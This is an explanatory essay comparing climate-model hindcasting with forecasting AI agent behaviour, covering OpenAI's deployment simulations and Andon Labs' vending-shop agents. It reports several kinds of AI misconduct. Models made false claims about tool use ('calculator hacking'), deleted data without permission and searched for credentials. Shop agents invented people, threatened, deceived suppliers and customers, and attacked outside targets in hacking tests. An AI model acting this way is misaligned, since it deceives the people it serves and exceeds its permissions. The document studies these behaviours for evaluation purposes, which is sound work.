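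A weak baseline can therefore make a poor model look good. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (Aitken, Tippett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an official who buys a rainfall forecast because it beats the historical average by 30 per cent, without knowing that free models beat that average by 45 per cent. The paper also warns against counting only successes, since a flood model that predicts the last three floods to within a day might also predict seven that never came. A simulator that predicts every real breakdown of an agent could be equally useless if it also predicts breakdowns in most of the healthy shops.

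### The forecast after Mount Pinatubo

One of the clearest tests of a climate model was a forecast published before the outcome was known. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991 and put 20 to 30 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed droplets that reflect sunlight. In *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* (1992), Hansen, Lacis and colleagues used a NASA climate model to predict that strong cooling would begin late in 1991 and peak late in 1992, and that record warmth would return later in the decade. They warned that a developing El Niño could delay the coldest point until 1993.

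*'Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie*, published in The Christian Science Monitor before the predicted peak, quotes James Hansen calling the eruption "an acid test" of his ability to simulate climate. Temperature reports at the end of 1992 confirmed his prediction of about half a degree of cooling, according to *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, a news item in *Science*. A more detailed comparison by Hansen's team, *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* (1996), found that the simulated surface cooling was somewhat greater than the real cooling and that the simulated warming of the stratosphere ended too soon.

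The team used a model already used for greenhouse predictions, so nobody had adjusted it to fit this eruption. But the test covered only part of what matters for long-term warming, because the response to a brief shock depends only weakly on how much the planet would eventually warm under a lasting change. Similarly, an evaluator who correctly predicts how an agent copes with a week without deliveries has learned little about whether the agent will keep its accounts in order for a year.

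### Seventeen old projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) scored 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten were consistent, four projected too much warming and three too little. The average skill, measured against a baseline of no temperature change, was 0.69.

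A projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases, or because the modellers guessed future emissions wrongly. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues compared how much warming the models and the real climate produced per unit of forcing. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

For example, the middle scenario in a 1988 study by Hansen's team overstated later warming by about 54 per cent, which gave it a skill of only 0.48. But its forcing also grew 27 per cent faster than the real forcing, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. When Hausfather and colleagues allowed for this, the skill rose to 0.79.

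For other projections, the same correction exposed errors that had cancelled out. A 1970 projection by J. M. Mitchell had a skill of 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 for warming per unit of forcing. Like several models of that decade, it ignored the time the ocean takes to absorb heat, so it warmed too much for a given forcing. It also left out every human influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak and largely offset the excess warming.

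A short record makes any such score uncertain. The IPCC's 2001 projection passed both tests, but with only 16 years of observations, its skill per unit of forcing could plausibly be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.98.

Evaluators of agents also need to separate errors in a simulator's inputs from errors in its simulated behaviour. Suppose a simulator predicts 40 sales a day for a shop that really made 30. If it assumed 400 passers-by and only 300 came, one in ten bought something in both cases, so the simulated customers may be realistic and the simulator needs a better estimate of foot traffic. If 400 people did walk past, the traffic estimate was right and the simulated customers buy too readily.

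Hausfather and colleagues had to assume that warming is proportional to forcing, an assumption that worked poorly for a 1988 scenario whose forcing stopped growing after 2000. Evaluators can avoid it by rerunning the simulator with the real foot traffic. But they should supply real values only for things the agent can't affect. They shouldn't supply the wholesale prices that the real agent negotiated, for example, because the simulator is supposed to predict those.

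### Recent mismatches and their possible causes

A model that predicts global temperature well can still get other things wrong. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw et al., 2025) reviewed how well current climate models reproduce the trends of past decades when given forcings based on observations. Most models reproduce the trends in global temperature, atmospheric moisture and marine heatwaves. But most also simulate a shrinking temperature difference between the western and eastern tropical Pacific since 1979, whereas the real difference has grown. Of 495 simulations, only one had a trend as large as the average observed trend, and only 20 exceeded the lowest estimate from observations.

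Such a mismatch doesn't always mean the model is wrong. Simpson and colleagues list five possible causes, each with an equivalent in a simulated shop.

| Possible cause | Climate example | Shop equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong response to the forcing | Some models probably warm too much when greenhouse gases rise | Simulated customers barely react to higher prices |
| Wrong amount of internal variability | Simulations vary too little to include the real trend | The code adds too little random noise to daily sales |
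| Wrong forcing | Different aerosol data may explain why newer models simulate summer storms better | The simulator assumes too many passers-by |
| Errors in the observations | Some estimates of tropical air circulation appear to be wrong | Sales records leave out stolen or refunded goods |
| Unfair comparison | A supposed rise in winter cold extremes vanished when researchers allowed for changes in where measurements existed | The real shop closes on Sundays but the simulated one doesn't |

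Agreement with the past can also mislead. In one generation of climate models, only the simulations that warmed too much reproduced the full decline of Arctic sea ice. The more quantities researchers check, the more mismatches they will find by chance. An evaluator who tests 40 quantities at the 5 per cent level should expect about two false alarms even from a perfect simulator.

### Tuning a model to fit the past

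A simulation may match the past only because its builders adjusted it until it did, a process climate scientists call tuning or calibration. Mauritsen and colleagues (2012) described changing uncertain numbers in their model, many of them related to clouds, to bring its energy balance and temperature close to the observed values. Climate scientists also commonly tune the effect of aerosols, small airborne particles that mostly cool the planet. *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl, 2013) explains that scientists know too little about how aerosols alter clouds to calculate this effect from physics, so they usually choose the strength that best fits past data.

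Jeffrey Kiehl showed in 2007 how different climate models can reach the same answer. Models that were more sensitive to forcing tended to have a weaker total forcing, mostly because they included more cooling from aerosols. They could therefore match twentieth-century warming as well as less sensitive models did, but they would predict more future warming if aerosol pollution fell.

Simulated shops carry the same risk. If a team reads the transcripts and rewrites the simulated customers' instructions until the conversations look real, the customers' purchases may not become any more realistic. In Zhou and colleagues' test, more realistic wording didn't improve GPT-5-mini's predictions.

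### Whether the same data can tune and confirm

Steele and Werndl argue that a climate model's agreement with an observation can be a reason to trust it even if modellers tuned the model to fit that observation. Many climate scientists disagree. Steele and Werndl treat every possible setting of a model as a separate hypothesis. Tuning uses new data to judge which settings are more probable, and the same data can make one whole design more probable than another.

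They illustrate this with a straight line, *y* = α*t* + β, and a curve, *y* = α*t*² + β. Suppose these are two designs for predicting a new shop's sales, where *y* is the number of crates sold in week *t*. α and β can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so each design has 16 versions, all equally plausible at the start. The shop sells 3, 5 and 7 crates in its first three weeks. Assume prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 crates.

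The best straight line, 2*t* + 1, fits the sales exactly. The best curve, *t*² + 1, gives 2, 5 and 10. To compare the designs fairly, the evaluator calculates how probable the sales are under each version, counting a perfect fit as 1, and averages over all 16. The average is 0.26 for the straight line and 0.027 for the curve. The sales are therefore about ten times as probable under the straight line, which raises its probability from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent if these are the only two designs. The evaluator has used the same three numbers to find the best setting and to compare the designs.

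The averaging is essential because a good fit is weaker evidence for a design that could have fitted almost anything. For example, a third design might have a separate setting for each week, adjustable to any whole number from 1 to 20. It too could fit the sales perfectly, but its average over all 8,000 versions is only about 0.014. Steele and Werndl avoid this complication by giving their two designs the same number of settings, and they note that statisticians disagree about how to compare designs of different complexity.

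The philosopher John Worrall argues that data used to work out the details of an already accepted theory support those details but not the theory itself. Steele and Werndl reply that this can't be a general rule, because one design may fit the data better than its rival, as with the line and the curve. In a 2015 response to them, Mathias Frisch defends a weaker version of the opposing view, that in some cases, including the tuning of climate models, a successful prediction supports a model more than a fit to data the modellers already had does.

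Steele and Werndl accept other limits on what past data can show. A detective who suspects someone because of an earring at the crime scene can't then count the earring as further evidence against them. Past data also can't favour one prediction of the future over another if the future doesn't depend on the past in the relevant way. And it is hard to say how strongly data support a model overall if the true explanation may be one nobody has thought of.

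Steele and Werndl's argument is sound for the line and the curve, but few builders of simulated shops could apply it, because they would have to list the possible versions of the simulator and judge how plausible each was before seeing the data. A team that has rewritten its simulated customers' instructions dozens of times has no such list and can't say how many other versions it would have accepted. Testing on data the team has never used is a practical way around this problem, though Steele and Werndl are right that logic doesn't require it.

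### Replaying real events

Evaluators can avoid tuning much of the simulated world by replaying real events. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026. Agents forecast the answers to 330 questions, such as who would become Nepal's next prime minister. On each simulated day, they could search articles published up to that date and revise their forecasts.

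The best agent, which used GPT 5.5, ranked the right answer first on 25 per cent of the questions. The researchers also measured skill on a scale where a confident correct forecast scores 1, no forecast 0 and a confident wrong one −1. In their usual harnesses, the agents built on openly available models scored below zero, which is worse than making no forecast.

The replay also revealed a weakness that appears only over time. GPT 5.5 was 31.2 per cent accurate when it received each question separately, one day before the answer became known. In the replay it had access to the same news, but its final accuracy was 24.8 per cent, partly because it didn't update its earlier forecasts well enough.

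Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only tasks in which the agent's actions don't significantly change the world. *ReLiveGym*'s replayed news and prices have the same limitation. A forecast of Nepal's next prime minister has almost no effect on who gets the job, but a shop's prices affect its sales. If a can actually sold for $2 and the agent charges $3 in the replay, the sales records can't show how many customers would still have bought it. An evaluator could replay the weather and foot traffic and simulate the customers' choices, but would have to test those simulated choices separately.

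### When the agent already knows what happened

A replay can also fail because the agent's training data describe the period being replayed. An agent trained on reports of last summer's heatwave might order extra drinks in May and seem to have good judgement. The language models that play customers could also have been trained on those reports.

Telling a model to ignore later events helps only partly. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split models' explanations of their forecasts into separate claims, checked when each claim became public, and measured how much each one influenced the forecast. They told three models to use only information from before a set date. On questions whose answers became known before the models' training data ended, later information still accounted for 1.0 to 5.2 per cent of the influence. When the models had a search tool that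 was supposed to filter by date, the figure rose to 4.7 to 13.1 per cent.

Search also caused leaks on questions resolved after the training data ended, where the models couldn't have memorised the answer. Later information accounted for 17 to 19 per cent of the influence on those questions. Goel and colleagues found an example while testing a commercial search engine. On the simulated date of 30 January 2026, an agent searched for the favourites in the women's Olympic downhill and received a page dated 9 January that already listed the medallists of the February race. The researchers switched to a fixed archive of news articles and blocked the agents' access to the live web.

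The choice of test cases can reveal outcomes too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a company that shuts down. Journalists then write less about it, so researchers who build questions from later news are less likely to ask about it. The presence of a question about a company is therefore some evidence that it survived. An evaluator who tests a simulator only on shops that are still open would similarly leave out most of the failures.

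Even a vague memory of what happened can greatly improve a model's forecasting score. If a model without leaked knowledge would give a 40 per cent chance to an event that later happened, its squared error would be 0.6², or 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70 per cent, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that leaked knowledge that moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes a fraction *w*(2 − *w*) of the squared error.

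Researchers often look for leaked answers by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. Zhang and Stadie prove that this comparison can't separate leaked answers from legitimate knowledge of recent events. They scored five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these events, the pattern researchers usually take as a sign of leakage.

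They propose two better methods. One looks for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, because ordinary knowledge should fade gradually. The other uses a second model whose training data end before the test period. Suppose the first model's squared error is 0.05 lower on events before its cutoff than on events after it, and the second model's error is 0.03 lower on the same earlier events than on the later ones. The 0.02 difference is the estimated effect of leakage. This comparison works only if both models benefit equally from recent knowledge. If the second model is too weak to use that knowledge, the estimate will overstate the leakage.

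Both methods need many events with known dates, which one shop rarely provides. Choosing a period after the model's training cutoff is simpler but limits the horizon. If the training data end in January and the evaluator tests the model in December, only ten complete months are available, too few for a clean one-year hindcast.

For longer periods, the evaluator can test the simulator with an older agent that ran a real shop after its own cutoff. Climate scientists likewise learn from projections made in the 1970s, although the models behind them are outdated. But a simulator that predicted the old agent well may fail with a new one, for example if the new agent bargains in ways the simulated suppliers can't handle.

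### A protocol for agent hindcasts

An evaluator could combine these precautions as follows.

1. **Record the cutoffs.** List the training cutoff of every language model involved, including those that play customers or grade the results. Start the test period after the latest one. If that is impossible, say which models may know the outcome. Give the agent only frozen documents from before each simulated date.

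2. **Set aside real deployments.** Choose from the shops that were open at the start of the period, including those that later closed. With 30 shops, the team might tune the simulator on 20 and keep ten for the test. The test should also use later months, because shops open at the same time share the same weather and holidays. Aitken and colleagues warn of this problem in weather forecasting, where a new set of measurements is no real test if it covers days the model trained on.

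3. **Register the prediction.** Before anyone on the team sees the test records, give an outside party the frozen simulator, the predictions, the baseline and the largest acceptable errors. OpenAI has scored forecasts of its own models' behaviour in deployment, where the outcome was still unknown. If possible, the evaluator should do the same for the next few months of the real shop, since no model can have read about them.

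4. **Score the forcing separately.** Run the simulator once with the foot traffic and weather that the team expected, and again with the real figures, repeating both versions enough times to average out chance. The first score shows how useful the forecast would have been to the owner. The second shows how well the simulator represents the shop when its outside conditions are right. Score parts such as sales and supplier prices as well as profit, to catch errors that cancel out.

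5. **Disclose every change.** Report any differences between the tested agent and the one the owner will use, such as a newer model or different memory software. If the team changes its definition of a breakdown after seeing the results, it should publish the scores under both definitions. Once it uses the results to improve the simulator, those ten shops become tuning data and the next test needs new ones.

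## Scoring forecasts of model behaviour against deployment

OpenAI has tested its own forecasts in much this way. When it replaces a chat model, it already has records of real conversations with the old model, and within weeks of the release it can see how the new one behaves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used these records to forecast how often models in the GPT-5 series would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what the models did after release.

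### Replaying conversations with a new model

The method has five steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, using software that resembles the real service.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
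4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the language model that grades each kind, and record how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grading to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

Suppose a user sent GPT-5.2 four messages about an essay, and the random draw picks the third message. GPT-5.4 then receives the user's first three messages and GPT-5.2's first two replies, and writes its own third reply.

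The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. They came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the rates they report describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

The study tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered harmful replies, such as hate or help with violent crime. The rest were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. The same grader, GPT-5 Thinking, judged the simulated and the real replies, so comparing them tests the simulation but not the grader. If the grader missed half of all false claims, the simulated and real rates would both be half their true values, and the forecast would still look accurate.

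For GPT-5.4, the team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed its main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, it did the whole exercise retrospectively.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from nearly perfect to badly wrong. These six categories show the range, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

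| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| False statements about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

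OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale across all three releases, and a median error of a factor of 1.5. But a high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 when the simulation provides the forecast and about 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used instead.

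Predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common is a better test. OpenAI's older method, Challenging Prompts, gives each model real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine categories of harmful content. In 13 cases across the three releases, the real rate in one of these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54 per cent).

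The simulation did predict better than the older tests, but the difference rests on few cases. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremism, where every model scored zero and the tests could not predict a rise or a fall. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, for which the team had not seen the outcomes. The simulation was right in all four of these and the older tests in two. If smaller changes are also counted, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older tests in 16.

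The simulation forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour no better than the assumption that the model would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of incidents they later counted. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). Common behaviours affect this average most. The simulation scored much better on false statements about tools and much worse on fabricated facts. These differences nearly cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining gap.

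The simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works best where a forecast matters most. The comparison partly guarantees this result, because a forecast of no change must be wrong wherever the rate changed a lot. A developer also can't know beforehand which categories will change that much.

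The simulation's rates were closer to deployment rates than those from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). That result is also less firm than it looks, because *p* changed with each revision. It was 0.13 with the forecasts filed before the release and 0.006 with the revised forecasts, then rose to 0.047 when the team corrected an error that had made the older tests look worse. The team made this correction after seeing the outcomes, so it doesn't present the final figure as confirmation.

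The forecast for hate is a typical success. When GPT-5.4 continued conversations from GPT-5.2's users, 25.1 of every 100,000 replies contained hate. The real rate in deployment was 39.0, so the forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.6. Assuming no change would have given 17.9, too low by a factor of 2.2, and the estimate from the older tests was 18.6, too low by a factor of 2.1. The forecast missed by 13.9 incidents per 100,000 replies and the no-change assumption by 21.1, so the forecast's skill was 1 − 13.9/21.1, or 0.34. A developer using the forecast would have correctly expected more hate but underestimated the increase.

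The search for unlisted misbehaviour has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found it by running their search on a simulation of that release. They consider this limited evidence because it covers a single, fairly common behaviour. Their search of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. They calculated that they would probably have noticed any new type of misbehaviour that occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 replies, assuming the search never misses a behaviour that appears ten or more times in the sample.

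### Changed conversations and an unfaithful test environment

A forecast of this kind can fail for two reasons. People may use the new model differently, so that the old conversations no longer represent its conversations in deployment. The test software may also differ from the real service, so that the model behaves differently even in the same conversation.

Williams and colleagues separated the two with an extra simulation after the release, much as an evaluator would rerun a shop hindcast with the real foot traffic. They took conversations that users had really had with GPT-5.4, removed its last reply and had GPT-5.4 write a new one in the test software. The model and the conversations were now the right ones, so apart from chance, any remaining difference from the real rate came from the software. The total error is then a product:

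real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate in the extra simulation) × (rate in the extra simulation / forecast)

The first factor measures the effect of the unfaithful environment, and the second measures the effect of the change in conversations. If one is above 1 and the other is below 1, they partly cancel.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference.

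Changes in the conversations may be harder to fix, because future conversations can't be sampled in advance. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, although OpenAI also changed its models' standing instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to allow for seasonal differences, but now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

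### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

A coding agent is harder to replay than a chat, because a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them or contact other computers. The files have changed by the time of the test. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems would also risk the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4, invent the tools' responses instead. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had been the agent in those records, and GPT-5.5, then unreleased, took over for the final turn. The model that played the tools had four aids:

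- the original record, so that an identical command could get an identical answer, including any temporary failure;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and their responses;
- read-only access to network services.

In the realism test, a second copy of GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated version of the same turn and picked the one it judged to be real. Without the aids, it picked the simulated version 11.6 per cent of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Each aid helped by itself, and the benefits added up.

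This result is impressive, but the same model served as judge and tool simulator, and a judge may miss flaws that it would also produce. The original record is also less useful when the new agent takes a different path from the old one, which becomes more likely the longer it works. In a more direct check, GPT-5.4 redid its own final turns with simulated tools, and its rates of misbehaviour were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. For GPT-5.5, the study gives a forecast but doesn't score it against later use.

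### Later forecasts

OpenAI still uses the method but has found it hard to keep the measurements unchanged. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI used GPT-5.4's conversations to forecast how often GPT-5.5 would produce harmful content. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the next models, states that OpenAI could not score those forecasts fairly because it had since changed the simulation so much. OpenAI could have avoided this by keeping a working copy of the old software and running it on the new conversations.

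In the same report, OpenAI switched to simulating both the new model and the old one on the same conversations, so that errors affecting both equally would cancel. Previously, it had compared a simulated rate for the new model with a real rate for the old one. The new method predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40 per cent more disallowed sexual content than the old model and about 40 per cent fewer harmful replies about mental health. When GPT-5.5 redid its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Some of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

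The report contains one forecast about coding agents that OpenAI could check. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would perform seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use. This was not a pure forecast, because some of the replayed work came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

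OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks. An automatic monitor flagged seriously unwanted actions in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. If the flags were independent and the models equally prone to such actions, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about twice in 10,000 comparisons. The gap remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed signs of suspecting a test. But Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, so an overall improvement can hide a category that got worse. The judge picked the simulated turn as real only 42.6 per cent of the time, a little further from 50 per cent than in the first study.

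Testers outside the company can't replay its private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Rates estimated from about 100,000 of these conversations were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates for recent OpenAI models in 95 per cent of cases. In the main study's comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. But errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as promising to carry on working in the background. Most WildChat conversations are short, and few involve tools, so an outside evaluator of agents would need a different collection.

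The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra with language models simulating all the tools. OpenAI reports that the institute gave the agent difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. These figures are projections, and turning them into a forecast would require a random sample of real work like the one OpenAI started from.

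### From one reply to several months

The main study simulates only one reply from the new model in each conversation, after earlier replies written by the old model. It therefore doesn't capture how the new model's mistakes affect its later replies or how users react to it. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments, but they were estimating misbehaviour per chat reply. A shop's accounts can go wrong over months even if few individual messages look bad.

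The rate of lies per reply also doesn't determine how many shops will have a lie over a year. Suppose an agent running a shop sends 5,000 replies a year and lies in 10 of every 100,000. On average, there will be one lie a year for every two shops. If the lies are independent, about 39 per cent of shops will have at least one that year. If one lie usually leads to 49 more that cover it up, only about 1 per cent of shops will have any, but those shops will have around 50 each. Grading single replies gives the same rate in both cases.

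OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain no example about 37 per cent of the time. But the same failure would occur about 50 times a day in a service that handles ten million messages daily.

To forecast months of an agent's work, an evaluator would have to fork a real deployment, that is, copy it with its full history and let the copy continue in simulation from a chosen moment. OpenAI's simulation is in effect a fork that lasts one turn, and a longer fork needs records that a chat log doesn't contain.

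| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Files, memory, permissions, scheduled jobs and unfinished orders at the moment of the fork | Giving the new agent the same job in the same state |
| Every outside event and its time, such as the weather or a supplier's closure | Replaying whatever the agent can't affect |
| Every tool call, its response and how long it took, including failures | Building and checking the simulated tools |
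| Copies of the agent's notes and memory at regular intervals | Finding when the simulated and real histories part |
| Corrections and help from people | Including the support that kept the real agent on track |
| Exact versions of the model, harness, simulator and graders | Scoring the forecast later with the same measurements |

The evaluator should first fork the deployed agent several times at each of many dates. Comparing these simulated runs with the real record after a day, a week and a month would show how fast the simulator's errors grow. The evaluator can then run the new agent from the same starting points. If the deployed agent's simulated profit is typically wrong by 5 per cent after a week and 60 per cent after a month, the evaluator might publish a one-week forecast for the new agent, but only a comparison of the two agents for the month.

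## Comparing simulated businesses with real ones

Andon Labs' simulated and real businesses are the closest thing to a paired test of agents over weeks and months, but the simulated businesses don't match the real ones well.

### Project Vend

The first phase of Project Vend ran for about a month in Anthropic's San Francisco office in spring 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and talked on Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Backlund explains in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, that the team used almost the same code as Vending-Bench and replaced only the simulated parts.

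In the simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into an average of $2,218. The one person who tried the same task reached $844, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*. The real shop lost money. Anthropic reports that the agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave other goods away, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also announced that it would end discount codes, but offered them again within days.

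Petersson told PYMNTS that the difference arose mainly because real customers could talk to the agent. In the first version of Vending-Bench, a formula produced the sales, so no customer could ask for a discount, and more runs of that simulation would never have exposed the weakness. But the office shop was partly staged too, with Andon Labs' staff playing the wholesalers and an email tool that couldn't send real emails. The trial therefore gave little evidence about how the agent would bargain with real suppliers.

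One kind of breakdown did appear in both settings. On 31 March 2025, the agent invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed out that no such person existed, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer, and then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. The episode resembles the simulated run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to the FBI. It also suggests that a colleague can't always stop such a breakdown, since the first correction made this one worse. The agent recovered after it noticed the date and explained the episode to itself as an April Fool's joke.

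For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the team switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It added software for tracking customers, a stock list that showed what each item had cost, and a web browser. New instructions made the agent research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. The business grew to four machines in three cities, and loss-making weeks became rare.

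| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase | Project Vend, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 |
| Customers | A sales formula | Office staff who could message the agent | Staff in three cities |
| Suppliers | GPT-4o | Andon Labs' staff | Suppliers that the agent found online |
| Human help | None | Restocking, and corrections in chat | The same, plus approval of every purchase |
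| Result | $500 grew to $2,218 on average | A loss | Few loss-making weeks |

The gap between the first two columns can't be attributed to simulation alone, because the model changed along with the customers and suppliers. PYMNTS lists nine models that Backlund and Petersson tested in the simulation, and Sonnet 3.7 is not among them. To isolate the effect of the simulation, an evaluator would have to run Sonnet 3.7, with the tools it had in the office, in a simulated shop whose customers can haggle. If it made money there, the simulated customers would probably explain the gap.

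The improvement between the two phases is just as hard to explain. Anthropic credits the new procedures and tools, but also notes that its employees were tiring of pressing the agent for deals. Anthropic then lent the agent to reporters at The Wall Street Journal, who tried the setups from both phases. The business was bankrupt after three weeks, according to the newspaper's report in the AI Incident Database. Some of the improvement in Anthropic's office may therefore have come from less demanding customers.

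### Generous in the office, ruthless in the simulation

Agents have also shown nearly opposite faults in simulated and real businesses. In the simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then considered not paying it because "every dollar counts". Other simulated agents invented rival offers to push suppliers' prices down. Agents running real vending machines in 2025 mostly gave too much away. Andon Labs describes one that sold $50 of store credit for $1 and let a customer buy a thousand of these credits. Nearly all the deception Andon Labs found in the real businesses consisted of agents inventing something to please a customer, such as a tool or a pricing team.

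The simulated agents may have been more ruthless because they were newer models, as most of the real examples come from 2025 and the simulated ones from 2026. The instructions also differed, and the office customers tried unusually hard to trick the agent, often several times a day. Even so, an owner who had seen only the simulation would have watched for the agent cheating suppliers and missed it giving away tungsten cubes.

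### A store, a café and four radio stations

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, which had a $100,000 budget and initially ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent designed the brand, chose the stock and hired the staff, but failed to schedule anyone for opening day, as SFist (2026) reported. From 4 March to 22 June, the shop took in $17,194 from 512 sales and spent $15,744 on the agent's use of language models, leaving $1,450 towards stock, wages and rent. By September, $60,000 of the budget remained, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

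Andon Labs' figures for the shop up to June also list Claude Opus 4.7, which then ranked first in the simulated vending business. Ranking first in the simulation clearly didn't guarantee a profit on Union Street, but the shop was a harder job, with rent and employees to pay. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs' operations use a lead agent with several helpers, whereas Vending-Bench has a much simpler harness.

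People also did some of the managing. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy, and the company's staff then reviewed and carried out the decision. A shop assistant told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. The shop's results therefore measure the combined performance of the agent and the people who keep it on track, and a simulation without such people would not be predicting the same thing.

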